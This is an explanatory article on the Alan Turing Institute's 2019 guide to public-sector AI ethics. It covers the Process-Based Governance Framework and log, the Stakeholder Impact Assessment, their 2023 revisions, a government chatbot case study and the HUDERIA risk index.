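# Process-based governance and stakeholder impact assessment in the Alan Turing Institute's 2019 guide to public-sector AI

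## The 2019 guide and where the two tools sit in it

David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* is a guide for public bodies on designing and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems responsibly. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, published it in June 2019 after working with two UK government bodies. Much of the guide explains values and principles, but it also gives project teams two tools. The Process-Based Governance (PBG) Framework is a template that places governance tasks at stages of an AI project and lists the people, dates and records for each. The Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA) is a set of questions about a system's effects on people and society. A team answers them early in the project and revisits them before launch and once the system is running.

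### Authorship and audience

Leslie was then an Ethics Fellow in the Institute's public policy programme, according to *Using AI in the public sector* (2019), a University of Southampton news item from the week the guide came out. The Institute had set up the programme in May 2018 to help governments work with data-intensive technologies. Its partners on the guide were the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which oversaw government AI policy as a joint unit of two departments, and the Government Digital Service, which leads the government's work on digital services.

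Those two bodies had reviewed the use of AI in the public sector between November 2018 and April 2019. In their foreword to the Government Digital Service and Office for Artificial Intelligence's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, three ministers reported that leaders needed to better understand the technology and its limits, and that delivery teams, the staff who build and run a service, needed more specific guidance on projects with AI components. The government wrote this guide in response and worked with the Turing on additional guidance about ethics and safety.

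Leslie addresses department and delivery leads directly, but the public record of *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* also lists data scientists, data engineers, domain experts and delivery managers as intended readers. He treats ethics as work for the whole team, because the people who understand the model often don't understand the service or the law around it.

Many civil servants will have seen the guide in a shorter form. In the print edition of the UK Government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, dated January 2020, the last of five chapters summarises Leslie's text and tells readers to consult the full version before acting on it. The chapter keeps his three levels and their names and gives the PBG Framework its own heading, but it omits the SIA. Under sustainability, it includes a point about technical safety and a reminder that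 designers and users should stay aware of a system's effects on individuals and society.

### Values, principles and process

Leslie calls his scheme an "ethical platform" and gives it three building blocks, each more concrete than the one before.

At the base are the SUM Values, which are meant to "Support, Underwrite, and Motivate" responsible projects. There are four: Respect for the dignity of individuals, Connect (dealing with one another openly and inclusively), Care for everyone's wellbeing, and Protect, which covers justice, social values and the public interest. Leslie drew them from bioethics, with its concern for individuals whom a technology may harm, and from human rights discourse, with its concern for what the law owes to everyone. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, the first of a later series of workbooks, paired each value with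 a risk:

- Respect answers the loss of personal autonomy.
- Connect answers the loss of human contact and empathy.
- Care answers poor-quality or hazardous outcomes.
- Protect answers bias, injustice and discrimination.

A team uses the SUM Values to judge whether a project is ethically permissible, and so whether it should go ahead at all. Under Respect, the team considers whether people will still be able to make free and informed decisions about their own lives. Under Protect, it considers effects on people and the environment, including future generations and the biosphere. Leslie describes the values as supplying "well-defined criteria", which seems generous because he neither ranks them nor sets a threshold at which a project fails. When two values conflict, he advises the team to discuss how to weigh them. The team therefore has to argue for its judgement of permissibility, and the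 result depends a good deal on who takes part in the discussion.

The FAST Track Principles, which come next, concern conduct. Leslie adds them partly because the SUM Values do not deal with the work of building and deploying a system. His other reason is more philosophical. When a person does something that takes intelligence, such as deciding a claim, we hold that person responsible for the decision and expect reasons for it. An AI system can take over the task but not the responsibility, and the principles are meant to fill that gap by assigning duties to the people around the system.

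Leslie's minimum standard for fairness, the F in FAST, is "discriminatory non-harm". It applies to systems that process social or demographic data, and it requires representative and accurate data, a model design without unreasonable or morally objectionable features, outcomes that do not discriminate, and users trained well enough to apply the system without bias. Accountability requires that an identifiable person can answer for every step (answerability) and that the team keeps records that let others check its work (auditability). Sustainability covers a system's lasting effects on people and society, as well as its technical safety, which Leslie breaks down into accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Transparency means being able to explain in everyday language why a model produced a given result, and to justify both that result and the process behind it.

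The PBG Framework is the third and most concrete block. It turns the values and principles into tasks within the project's workflow. Later Turing work calls these tasks governance actions, and they include SIAs and self-assessments for bias.

### Why the two tools fall under different principles

The SIA appears in the guide's chapter on Sustainability, and the PBG Framework in its chapter on Transparency. Both tools involve a team writing down what it has considered, but they are in separate chapters because Leslie distinguishes among the four principles, which he says "are not equal".

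Leslie calls accountability and transparency "end-to-end governing principles". They concern how people work, specifically whether someone is answerable at each stage and whether outsiders can follow and test what the team did. Fairness and sustainability are qualities of the system itself. Designers are accountable for achieving those qualities, and transparency about their practices and results lets others check whether they have. A team could keep immaculate records of an unfair system, or build a fair one and have no means of proving it. In Leslie's account, the governing principles provide the procedure for enforcing the standards of fairness and sustainability.

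Seen this way, the SIA belongs with Sustainability because it assesses the system's effects. Sustainability here covers more than the environment, although the assessment does include a question about the planet. The PBG Framework belongs with Transparency, specifically what Leslie calls process transparency, because it produces a visible and checkable account of how the team worked.

The levels overlap somewhat, because Leslie tells teams to begin their first SIA from the SUM Values and to use it to determine whether the project is permissible, which is also the main purpose of the first level. Leslie points out that fairness, accountability and transparency are data protection principles, binding under the General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Protection Act 2018 wherever a system processes personal data, but he does not include sustainability among them.

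### Proportionate governance

How much governance and assessment a project needs depends on the ethical challenges it raises. Leslie writes that a model that detects spam emails raises fewer than one that detects cancer in blood samples, and that software that sorts the post raises fewer than facial recognition in law enforcement. The government's summary also uses the spam filter, but compares it with a model that identifies vulnerable children, which is closer to a council's daily work.

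Leslie says governance should be proportional to the risks to individuals and the public. He describes low-stakes applications as ones that are not safety-critical, do not directly affect people's lives, and do not process potentially sensitive social or demographic data. These projects need "less proactive ethical stewardship", but they still need some, because every AI project at least diverts money, materials and expertise from other uses. Leslie likewise asks for a stakeholder impact assessment whether the system delivers a public service or does back-office administration.

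The guide does not provide a scoring system or risk tiers. Each team assesses the stakes of its own project and then decides how much governance the project needs. This keeps the guide usable across very different public bodies, but a team that underrates its risks at the start can give itself lighter governance for the rest of the project.

### Project phases and neighbouring checks

Both tools follow the phases that UK government teams use for digital services. In the UK Government's guide, a team uses the discovery phase to study users' needs and its own data and decide whether AI is suitable. In alpha, the team builds and evaluates a model. In beta, it deploys and maintains the model, connecting it to live data and the service's real decisions. Under Leslie's scheme, the team starts the first SIA in alpha, at "problem formulation", when it decides what the system will predict or optimise.

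He refers readers who are starting a project to the Data Ethics Framework, the government's general guidance on using data in the public sector, which his guide is meant to "complement and supplement". The government issued the framework in June 2018 to replace the UK Government's *Data science ethical framework* (2016). The 2018 version had seven principles and, as UKAuthority reported, a workbook for teams to record their ethical decisions. According to Computer Weekly's *Government updates data ethics framework*, the government rewrote it in 2020 around transparency, accountability and fairness, after finding "little awareness" of the earlier version among officials. In December 2025 it became the Data and AI Ethics Framework. The Turing was among the outside experts who helped with that revision, according to the UK Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025).

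Two other assessments have a basis in law, and the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) describes both. An organisation must complete a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A public body considers how its use of data affects people with protected characteristics, such as disability or race, in a document usually called an Equality Impact Assessment (EIA). The EIA helps the body show that it has complied with the Equality Act 2010 and the Public Sector Equality Duty.

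### From one guide to eight workbooks

At the start of the guide, Leslie says that the Turing will "shortly" release a workbook with case studies, exercises and practical tools to show how the guidance applies to concrete projects. That work was still under way in September 2021, when the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* listed an update of the guidance, in partnership with the Turing, among its actions for governing AI. The update was to include interactive workbooks for public sector staff.

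Leslie and his co-authors revised the guide between 2021 and 2023, with funding from the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They expanded the single workbook into a series of eight, each with case studies from a public sector field such as urban planning, healthcare or policing. The team launched the series on 2 November 2023 at a public event timed to coincide with the UK's AI Safety Summit (Queen Mary University of London, *AI at a Turning Point*). The first four workbooks were out by 12 December (Say, 2023, *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*). Leslie, Rincón and colleagues published the sixth, on safety, in 2024. By then, public bodies had had the guide, including its prototype SIA, for more than four years without the worked examples meant to go with it.

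In the revision, Leslie and colleagues kept the three levels and the SUM Values but replaced the FAST Track Principles with six SSAFE-D Principles: Sustainability, Safety, Accountability, Fairness, Explainability and Data Stewardship. They also gave each principle its own governance actions.

| SSAFE-D principle | Where the 2019 guide dealt with it | Governance actions in the 2023 workbook |
|---|---|---|
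| Sustainability | Sustainability (social effects) | Stakeholder Engagement Process; SIA |
| Safety | Sustainability (technical safety) | Safety self-assessment and risk management |
| Accountability | Accountability | PBG Log |
| Fairness | Fairness | Bias self-assessment and risk management; Fairness Position Statement |
| Explainability | Transparency | Explainability assurance management |
| Data Stewardship | Mainly Fairness (data fairness) | Data Factsheet |

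Safety and data stewardship became separate principles. The SIA stayed under Sustainability, alongside a new Stakeholder Engagement Process for deciding whom to involve in a project, how far and by what method. The PBG Framework's record, which Leslie had called a process log and discussed under Transparency, became the PBG Log and moved to Accountability. In 2019 the name "PBG Framework" referred only to the third building block, but the 2023 workbook uses it for both that block and the whole three-level scheme.

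## How the Process-Based Governance Framework and its log work

Leslie designed the PBG Framework to address two obstacles to public accountability. The first, which he calls the accountability gap, is that a model can't be held accountable for a decision as an official can. The second is that many people work on each project, so it may be hard to work out which of them is responsible if the system harms someone. A typical project includes department and delivery leads, technical experts, staff who procure and prepare data, policy and domain experts, and the staff who use the finished system.

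### Answerability and auditability

Answerability requires the people responsible for each step to be able to explain and justify a result, and the process behind it, in language a non-specialist can follow. Leslie wants their reasons to be sincere, consistent, sound and impartial, which is much harder to check than whether they gave a reason.

For auditability, the team has to record how it designed the system, where the data came from and what happened to the data at each stage. Peers and overseers must also be able to examine the system while it runs, so the team has to build a model whose results they can reproduce and whose data processing they can monitor.

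Leslie distinguishes between accountability before and after launch. Anticipatory accountability covers the decisions a team makes while designing and developing the system. Remedial accountability covers what the team does afterwards to correct or justify the system's results, including explaining them to the people affected. He gives priority to the first because it can prevent harm, and treats the second as a necessary fallback.

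*Accountability in AI*, a later training web page from the Alan Turing Institute, gives a short example of each. In one, technical staff log who helped choose a model's features (input variables) and why they chose them. In the other, a rejected job applicant asks whether a CV-filtering system was biased. The organisation uses its records of bias mitigation to show how developers built the system, and explains which factors led to the rejection. Without records made at the time, it would have to reconstruct the developers' reasons while defending itself against a complaint. The records show what the developers did to prevent bias, but someone would have to examine the filter's results to find out whether it treated applicants fairly.

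### The 2019 design

Leslie's process has three components: standards of conduct for the team, the framework itself, and a log.

Leslie calls these standards professional and institutional transparency. Team members should act with integrity, honesty, sincerity, neutrality, objectivity and impartiality, and put the public interest above other concerns. They should also keep the project as open to public scrutiny as possible. He accepts withholding information when public-sector confidentiality is justified or when disclosure risks showing people how to game the service.

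A completed framework should set out:

- the team members and roles involved in each governance action
- the stages of the workflow at which the team needs to act
- the timeframes for follow-up, reassessment and monitoring
- the rules for logging activity so that others can audit it.

Leslie's self-assessment for bias shows how the parts of the framework fit together. While preparing the data, for example, the team identifies which kinds of fairness are at issue, looks for ways its project could fall short, then corrects problems and takes preventive steps. Leslie tells the project's managers to meet and map out who is involved at each stage from alpha through beta. In the framework, the team would also note when it will repeat the assessment and where it will record the results.

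A team can use the framework without changing its development method. The government's companion guide mainly follows CRISP-DM, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which divides a project into six phases from understanding the organisation's problem to deployment. Leslie says the framework works equally well with two related models, Knowledge Discovery in Databases (KDD) and SEMMA (Sample, Explore, Modify, Model, and Assess). The team attaches governance actions to its existing phases. Data preparation, for instance, would include work on the dataset's records as well as on the dataset.

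Leslie's map of AI transparency includes five records that the team produces along the way.

| Record | When the team works on it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder Impact Assessment | Alpha, before launch and during beta | The system's effects on people and society |
| Safety self-assessment | Every stage, in one running document | How the team's practices measure up to the guide's technical safety goals |
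| Discriminatory non-harm self-assessment | Every stage | Risks of bias and the team's response to them |
| Fairness Position Statement | After choosing a formal definition of fairness and building it into the system | The fairness criteria in plain language, for publication |
| Dataset Factsheet | From alpha onwards | The data's origin, processing, storage and security, with the team's judgements about its quality and representativeness |

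The process log keeps these records in one digital place, along with technical data from modelling, training, testing, verification and implementation. Leslie wants the team to be able to use the log to show people affected by a decision that the team worked responsibly and that the result was justifiable.

The team can keep legitimately confidential material in the log out of public view and adapt the rest for readers with different interests and expertise. An auditor might need the test results for each version of a model, while someone refused a service would need a short account of the reasons. Leslie doesn't define the levels of access or say who should approve them, so the team has considerable control over how others see its work.

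### What later versions added

In the 2023 workbook, Leslie and colleagues gave teams a common project lifecycle on which to place the governance actions for the six SSAFE-D Principles. It has twelve stages in three phases:

- Design consists of project planning, problem formulation, data extraction or procurement, and data analysis.
- Development consists of preprocessing and feature engineering, model selection and training, model testing and validation, and model reporting.
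- Deployment consists of system implementation, user training, system use and monitoring, and model updating or deprovisioning (taking the model out of service).

Leslie and colleagues place the governance actions around this cycle in the diagram that accompanies their shorter guidance brief. Most actions appear more than once, including the SIA (three times) and the Data Factsheet (four times), so a team shouldn't treat either as a form to complete once and file.

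The Project Summary Report (PS Report) adds a check on the framework itself. The Alan Turing Institute's *Governance*, another page of the training material, explains that a team drafts both the report and the framework during project planning. The team uses its early analysis of stakeholders to choose governance actions in proportion to the risks, and provisionally assigns roles. In the PS Report, it then states whether those actions are enough to mitigate the possible harms, whether the chain of human accountability has gaps and how to repair them, and how the team will make sure that people understand their responsibilities. The team revisits these questions with each SIA and updates the framework accordingly.

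The Institute also argues for keeping strong accountability arrangements on projects that look low-risk, because a team's early assessment may miss a harm, and the records should already exist if that harm occurs. This offers some protection when a team underrates its risks, but only if it keeps good records for a project it doesn't expect to cause harm.

Two further questions in the PS Report deal with outside suppliers. The team has to say how it will maintain accountability, traceability and auditability for components it didn't build and for data it didn't collect. These questions matter because a supplier may hold information the team needs for its log, such as the sources of the training data.

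### The guide for the Department for Business and Trade

The most detailed version of these tools is *Process Based Governance in Action*, which the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) in October 2023. Its overview of the lifecycle has the usual twelve stages, but a later table has thirteen because it adds one for establishing monitoring tests. The Institute lists fourteen items that a team should have collected once it has fully implemented the framework, but only six of them have their own row in the sample log it provides.

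| Item | What the team records | Row in the sample log |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI? | Why the product does or doesn't count as AI | No |
| Project Summary Report | Purpose, data, uses, early risks and stakeholders | Yes |
| Roles and responsibilities | Who does what | Yes |
| Timeframes | Dates for action, follow-up and reassessment | No |
| Data Factsheet | Training data, and the data the system will use and produce | Yes |
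| Context-Based Risk Assessment | The scope, severity and likelihood of harm | No |
| Stakeholder Engagement Plan | How the team will involve users and affected people | Yes |
| Stakeholder Impact Assessment | Risks and harms that emerge from that engagement | Yes |
| Readiness Self-Assessment | How prepared the organisation and other stakeholders are | No |
| SSAFE-D core attributes | What each principle means for this project | No |
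| Bias Self-Assessment | Sources of bias and ways to reduce them | Yes |
| Data protection | A Data Protection Impact Assessment | No |
| Intellectual property assessment | Copyright and patent issues | No |
| Monitoring and evaluation plan | How and when the team will re-examine the live system | No |

The risk assessment, known as COBRA, helps a team decide how much stakeholder engagement a project needs. The team estimates the percentage of people the system could harm, and scores the severity and likelihood of that harm from 1 to 4. Any score above 1 should generally lead to in-depth engagement. This threshold is low, since a likelihood score of 1 means harm is unlikely.

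The sample log is a table with five columns: the governance action, who logged it, the artefact (the document the action produced), the date of the entry and the date it was last revisited. One completed row, for the Stakeholder Engagement Process, includes the name of the person who logged it, an updated PS Report as the artefact, an entry date of 30 June 2023 and a revisit date of 31 October. Besides the six items above, the log has rows for the framework itself and for self-assessments of safety and explainability, none of which are among the fourteen.

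The sample log only partly covers the four outputs of the 2019 framework. It has a column for the person who made an entry, who may not be the person responsible for the action. It has space for the last visit but not the next one, so a reader can't tell whether a reassessment is overdue.

The Alan Turing Institute says the DBT log should record the key questions and answers from ethical deliberation, as well as actions, roles, timeframes and protocols. The sample log has no column for these questions and answers, or for reasons and decisions. The Institute describes the log as "indexing" documentation, so the discussion presumably belongs in the artefacts. A reader would have to open the PS Report or the SIA to find out what the team thought.

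For procured systems, the Institute supplies a set of yes-or-no questions under headings such as interpretability, openness and security, and asks teams to document the evidence for each answer. The questions include whether the department, rather than the supplier, defined the problem and whether an independent person can audit the supplier's security assurances. A "no" should trigger closer examination, although this rule doesn't suit questions such as whether the purchase presents security risks, where "no" is the reassuring answer. If the department wants to buy a system that doesn't meet the principles, it should clearly assign that decision to a senior manager.

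### A worked example: the government chatbot

The DBT guide ends with three case studies, which the Alan Turing Institute rates with a traffic-light system. Green means the use is appropriate, amber means the team must first analyse and mitigate the risks, and red means the department shouldn't proceed. A chatbot that helps people find government publications gets green, using a large language model to draft reports gets amber, and a model for predicting fluctuations in international supply chains gets red.

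The chatbot case shows best of the three how a log might work, because it includes a trial. The Institute doesn't write a log entry for the case, but a team could assemble one from the details it gives.

| Part of the entry | Content for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Governance action and artefact | Project scoping, recorded in the PS Report |
| System | A third party's chatbot, further trained on publications from GOV.UK, with translation into seven languages |
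| Question for deliberation | Will any groups face barriers to using it? |
| Evidence | A trial with small business owners and civil servants |
| Answer | Yes. It was highly accurate in English, slightly less so in French, German and Spanish, and poor in Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi. |
| Decision | Green, subject to six recommendations |
| Change to the project | Translation only into languages that reach at least 95 per cent accuracy |
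| Name, log date and date of last revisit | For the team to supply |

The other recommendations are to show helpline details before a chat closes, make users accept terms and conditions, audit the system regularly, improve its performance in other languages, and assign staff to monitor it and respond to feedback.

An entry like this would give a reader far more information than the five columns of the sample log. It would show that the trial exposed a problem and that the team restricted the translation feature as a result. The reader could also question why the case contains no specific result for Arabic, one of the seven proposed languages. The Institute also does not explain how to measure the 95 per cent.

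The green rating is debatable too. The Institute's examples of red uses include a generative system that answers public enquiries without human supervision, on factual matters for which the enquirer could be held liable. A chatbot that directs businesses to official guidance is somewhat different because it mainly helps them find documents. But in the trial it sometimes missed the main publication on a subject and pointed to others that only mentioned it, so a business could act on the wrong document. The team may have a good answer to this objection, and a useful log would include it.

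### What a log can prove

A reader of a log in the form of the DBT sample can tell that a team carried out an assessment and returned to it, but not whether the assessment was any good. A team could complete every row after choosing its system, record only the concerns it had already resolved, and produce the same table as a team that had argued for weeks and changed its design. The Institute recognises that people can start working to a performance metric and lose sight of the goal, and completing rows in a log could have the same effect.

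Leslie also doesn't name anyone who must examine the log before a project goes ahead, though he wants the team to be able to show it to concerned parties and affected people. In the DBT guide, the Alan Turing Institute suggests several forms of peer review: an expert committee, a "red team" that looks for problems, workshops with outside stakeholders, and an independent review of the code. These would all test the team's reasoning better than the team could itself. But the Institute presents them as options and doesn't say what happens if the reviewers object.

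This is a serious omission on some accounts of accountability. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, also define accountability as answerability, but they identify three conditions that make it possible: recognition of an authority, interrogation, and limitation of power. They count the forum, the body to which someone answers, among its basic features. A process log identifies people who could answer and gives a questioner material to work with, but it doesn't create the forum or limit what the project team can do. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* similarly argues that transparency and related ideals can't achieve what people expect of them unless someone can be called to account for complying with them.

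Leslie's best defense is that he never meant the log to stand alone. His idea of auditability includes giving overseers access to the running system, so they can test it against what the team wrote. They need the log because, without dated records of the team's early reasoning, they would have to rely on the memories of people who might have an interest in the outcome of the review. Repeated assessments also help, because a reviewer can compare the first version with later ones and see what the team changed. The Institute also acknowledges that the tools of ethics may not produce the best decision every time, though they can lead to "thoughtful and defensible conclusions".

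This reply is convincing about why a team should keep a log, especially one with the questions and answers that the Institute asked DBT to record, but less so about whether the log will affect a decision. For that, someone outside the team has to read it in time. A department could improve the sample by adding columns for the decision, the reasons, any change to the project and the reviewer's name, but it would still have to give that reviewer the authority to send a project back.

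## How the Stakeholder Impact Assessment works

A process log can show that a team assessed its system's effects on people and when it did so, but the team does the assessing in the SIA. Leslie lists five purposes for it:

- to build public confidence that a public body has designed and deployed its system responsibly
- to strengthen the team's arrangements for accountability
- to uncover risks to individuals and the public that the team had missed
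- to support well-informed decisions and open ways of working
- to demonstrate forethought and due diligence, both inside the organisation and to the public.

These purposes can conflict. Uncovering a serious risk is a good use of an SIA, but it may not increase public confidence, so a team that mainly wants to look diligent has a reason not to search too hard for risks.

Leslie uses "stakeholders" mainly to mean the individuals a system affects, but he includes groups and organisations because a system can affect people as members of them. The people affected may never see the system. For instance, back-office software that sorts incoming casework may determine how long claimants wait.

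### The 2019 assessment

The team carries out the SIA at three points in the project, and each involves the public in some way.

| When | What the team considers | How the public is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, at problem formulation | Whether the project is ethically permissible, starting from the SUM Values | People can give their views on the SIA if the team expects significant ethical and social impacts |
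| Between alpha and beta, once the team has trained and tested the model | Whether the first assessment still holds for the finished model | The team publishes the updated SIA before launch |
| Beta, at intervals after launch | How the real effects compare with the expected ones, and how to repair any harm | The team holds a consultation before it re-assesses the system |

The template has four parts, and the team completes the first two in alpha. For the general questions in the first part, the team identifies the people the project is most likely to affect and the most vulnerable groups among them. It then considers effects on individuals, such as harm to their health or privacy, and on society, such as discrimination or a loss of social cohesion. For the second part, the team writes its own questions about the sector and the particular use, and states how it is dealing with each. The third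 and fourth parts are for the two later assessments. After launch, for example, the team checks whether the population has changed since it trained the model, which could make the predictions less accurate.

Leslie says the team "should" open its first SIA to the public when it expects significant impacts, and "should" publish the updated version before launch. It "must" set dates for re-assessment and for the consultation that precedes it. A team that underestimates the impacts could keep its first assessment private. It would still have to publish the SIA before launch, whatever impacts it expects, but by then it has a working model and will be reluctant to abandon it.

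### Turning an aim into a target variable

Some of the template's most useful questions are about the target variable, the outcome the system predicts or optimises for. A public body's aim is usually broad, such as finding good places to build homes. A model can learn only from what is in the data, so the team has to choose a measurable substitute, or proxy. Leslie asks whether the target variable's definition is "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable", whether it justifiably translates the project's aim into statistical terms, and whether that translation is still justifiable given its likely effects on the communities involved.

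*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) uses a fictional planning case to show why these questions matter. A council wants a model to search its whole area for sites suitable for housing. It plans to train and test the model on 1,300 local sites, labelling the half already allocated for residential use "suitable" and the unallocated half "unsuitable".

However, the council currently considers only sites that developers, landowners and estate agents propose. An unallocated site may be one the council rejected or one that nobody proposed. The council wants the model partly to find sites that nobody has proposed, yet it would be training the model to treat them as unsuitable. Testing wouldn't expose the mistake, because the test sites have the same labels, so someone has to ask what "unsuitable" means.

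### What changed in 2023

The same workbook contains the revised SIA, which has three sections, one each for the design, development and deployment phases. The team first considers whether an AI system is the right solution, a question missing from the 2019 template. To answer it, the team looks at the technologies and processes already in place, users' needs, the available data, its own resources and the nature of the policy problem. If the answer is no, the team could end the project before spending much money.

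Many of the other new questions concern rights. The team considers effects on freedom of thought, religion, expression, assembly and association, and on people's ability to take part in public affairs. Another question covers fair trials, effective remedies and the independence of judges. The 2019 template covered autonomy, privacy and equal treatment, but a team building software for a court would have found little in it about due process.

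The template includes the same question about discriminatory harassment twice. More seriously, its deployment section omits the 2019 question about how the existing assessment compares with the system's real effects. The omission looks accidental, since Leslie and colleagues call for this comparison in their instructions and use the question in the planning case. But a team working only from the template could miss the comparison.

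Leslie and colleagues no longer tell teams to make the SIA public before launch, or to open the first one to the public when impacts are significant. They ask instead for engagement in proportion to the potential impacts, and several questions call for stakeholders' input only "where appropriate". The template still has spaces for the dates of a public consultation, and the team must still set a timeframe for it, but a team could hold the consultation without releasing the assessment. One of the SIA's purposes is still to demonstrate due diligence to the wider public, which is hard to do if the team doesn't publish it.

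### Deciding whom to involve

Teams now use the SEP to decide who takes part in the SIA. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One*, divide the SEP into three steps. The team first scopes the project and analyses its stakeholders, including how vulnerable and influential they are. Next it reflects on its "positionality", meaning how its members' backgrounds, education and place in the organisation affect what they notice. A team with no disabled members, for example, might overlook a barrier that a disabled person would spot immediately. Finally, the team chooses an objective for engagement and a method to suit that objective.

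| Objective | What stakeholders can do | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Learn about decisions | Newsletters, letters, app notifications |
| Consult | Comment on topics the team has chosen | Online surveys, interviews |
| Partner | Help choose the topics and share in decisions | Focus groups, citizens' panels |
| Empower | Set the agenda and make decisions | Citizens' panels, citizens' juries |

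How much control the team gives the people affected depends on how much harm the system could do and on what the team doesn't know. It should give them more control if the risks are high and the team has little in common with them. A citizens' jury, for instance, brings together 12 to 24 local people for two to seven days to deliberate on an issue. The team does the first round of the Stakeholder Engagement Process internally, using desk research, and records it in the Project Summary Report. It then revisits its choices with each Stakeholder Impact Assessment.

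Leslie and colleagues warn that engagement can be "cosmetic", a way to legitimise a project without meaningful participation. They advise the team to set a clear objective and document it, which at least lets an outsider compare the stated objective with what happened. But one of the objectives is "inform", and a team that chooses it tells people about decisions without giving them any way to change those decisions. A team with a small budget or a tight deadline may also settle for less participation than the risks warrant, in which case it should record its reasons.

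### Weighing housing against consultation

The planning case shows how a team might use the assessment when two values conflict. The council wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable. It now takes up to ten months to allocate sites and up to three months to decide each planning application, partly because it consults the neighbours. Under the proposal, the model would classify every site, staff would review the suitable ones, and the council would hold one public consultation on the list. Sites that passed would have approval in advance, so the council would skip the consultation with neighbours and process each application within two working weeks.

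Workshop participants consider the proposal from the viewpoints of fictional residents and staff. Hayley, for example, lives in an overcrowded flat with her family and needs a bigger home soon. Ali, who is 17, helps run a community garden and worries that developers are taking the area's green space.

Leslie and colleagues describe this as a conflict between public welfare and the value of Connect, since consultation builds trust between council staff and residents. On the consequences-based approach they suggest, the benefit of faster housing might outweigh the damage to social cohesion, while on their principles-based approach, the council might have a duty to protect those relationships even if neglecting them would allow more homes. Leslie and colleagues say only that the choice of approach may depend on the context, so a team could pick the one that supports the answer it already prefers.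 The method seems more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

The assessment also depends on who speaks. Leslie and colleagues set out conditions for a good discussion, including sincerity, freedom from coercion and an equal opportunity to contribute, but they accept that real discussions rarely meet them. For example, a data scientist will probably sound more authoritative than a teenager. Leslie and colleagues recommend that teams examine these imbalances openly and offer training and technical resources to people who have lacked them.

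Participants then vote on whether to build the system, but in the script the council goes ahead whatever they decide. It does make some sensible changes, dropping approval in advance, bringing back the consultation with neighbours, and starting with a small area, to be expanded only after further SIAs. Staff would still save time because the model's interface would put the information about each site in one place. These changes resolve much of the original conflict before anyone has built the model.

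The second SIA is less successful. During development, the team finds that the model isn't producing enough suitable sites, so they remove a feature that measured green and public space. After a change in planning policy, they also start to include commercial buildings. They record both changes and identify a risk to local businesses, but they don't list the loss of green space as a potential harm.

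After launch, a developer applies to build on Ali's garden, and landlords refuse to renew the leases of local businesses. Another resident, Katherine, gets an accessible home, but the only leisure facilities nearby have closed. The model's data are also out of date. The team has to choose between updating the model and withdrawing it. Updating it would restore the green-space feature and keep the team on course to meet its housing target, but small businesses would continue to suffer. Withdrawing it would give residents a say in what counts as "affordable", but housebuilding would return to its old pace.

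### HUDERIA, a fuller method based on human rights

While the Turing was revising its guide, some of the same researchers developed a more detailed assessment for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) set out the original proposal. The Council's AI committee adopted a revised version, the HUDERIA Methodology, on 28 November 2024.

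HUDERIA appears to be based on the SIA, but the evidence is limited. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) credits the Turing with the original proposal and doesn't mention the SIA. The clearest borrowing is by the 2023 SIA, which repeats almost word for word a question from the 2021 HUDERIA proposal about the human rights practices of every business in a system's value chain. The proposal also included versions of the SEP and PS Report two years before the workbooks came out.

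The adopted method has four elements:

- **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA):** the team looks for risk factors in the system and its setting, maps possible impacts and decides how much further assessment it needs.
- **Stakeholder engagement process:** the team involves people the system may affect, if it decides that this step is necessary.
- **Risk and impact assessment:** the team examines each potential harm in more detail.
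- **Mitigation plan:** the team tries first to avoid harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and compensates them where nothing else works.

The team reviews the assessment throughout the system's life. During COBRA, the team also answers "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether existing technology would solve the problem better. It can end the project at this point if the system would be incompatible with human rights.

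The 2021 proposal also had a formula for grading each potential harm:

Risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

| Component | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 (moderate or minor) | 4 (catastrophic) |
| People affected | 0.5 (up to 10,000) | 2 (over 1 million) |
| Likelihood | 1 (unlikely) | 4 (very likely) |

A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. In a sample report by Leslie and colleagues, discrimination scores 3 for gravity, 1 for the number of people and 2 for likelihood, which makes it a moderate risk with a total of 6.

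Risk analysts commonly multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues add them, partly because they treat the scales as roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the harm or its likelihood. An unlikely catastrophe affecting over a million people scores 7 (4 for gravity, 2 for the number of people affected and 1 for likelihood). A minor harm that is very likely to affect as many people also scores 7 (1 + 2 + 4). If the team multiplied severity (gravity plus people affected) by likelihood, the catastrophe would score 6 and the minor harm 12.

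*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticizes the index for letting severity contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4 without adequately explaining the ratio. The gravity scale also ties the seriousness of a harm to how long it lasts, so a critical but temporary harm has no obvious place on it. A harm to every member of a community of 5,000 would get the lowest score for the number of people affected. Leslie and colleagues called devising the metric "a thorny endeavour" and meant the results to be provisional. They left the proportion of a group at risk and the reversibility of the harm to the fuller assessment.

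Users consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm. The Council of Europe left the authorities or project teams to decide how to combine these factors, which they can do with numbers, a risk matrix or a qualitative judgement. This avoids the problems of the 2021 index, but two teams could grade the same system differently.

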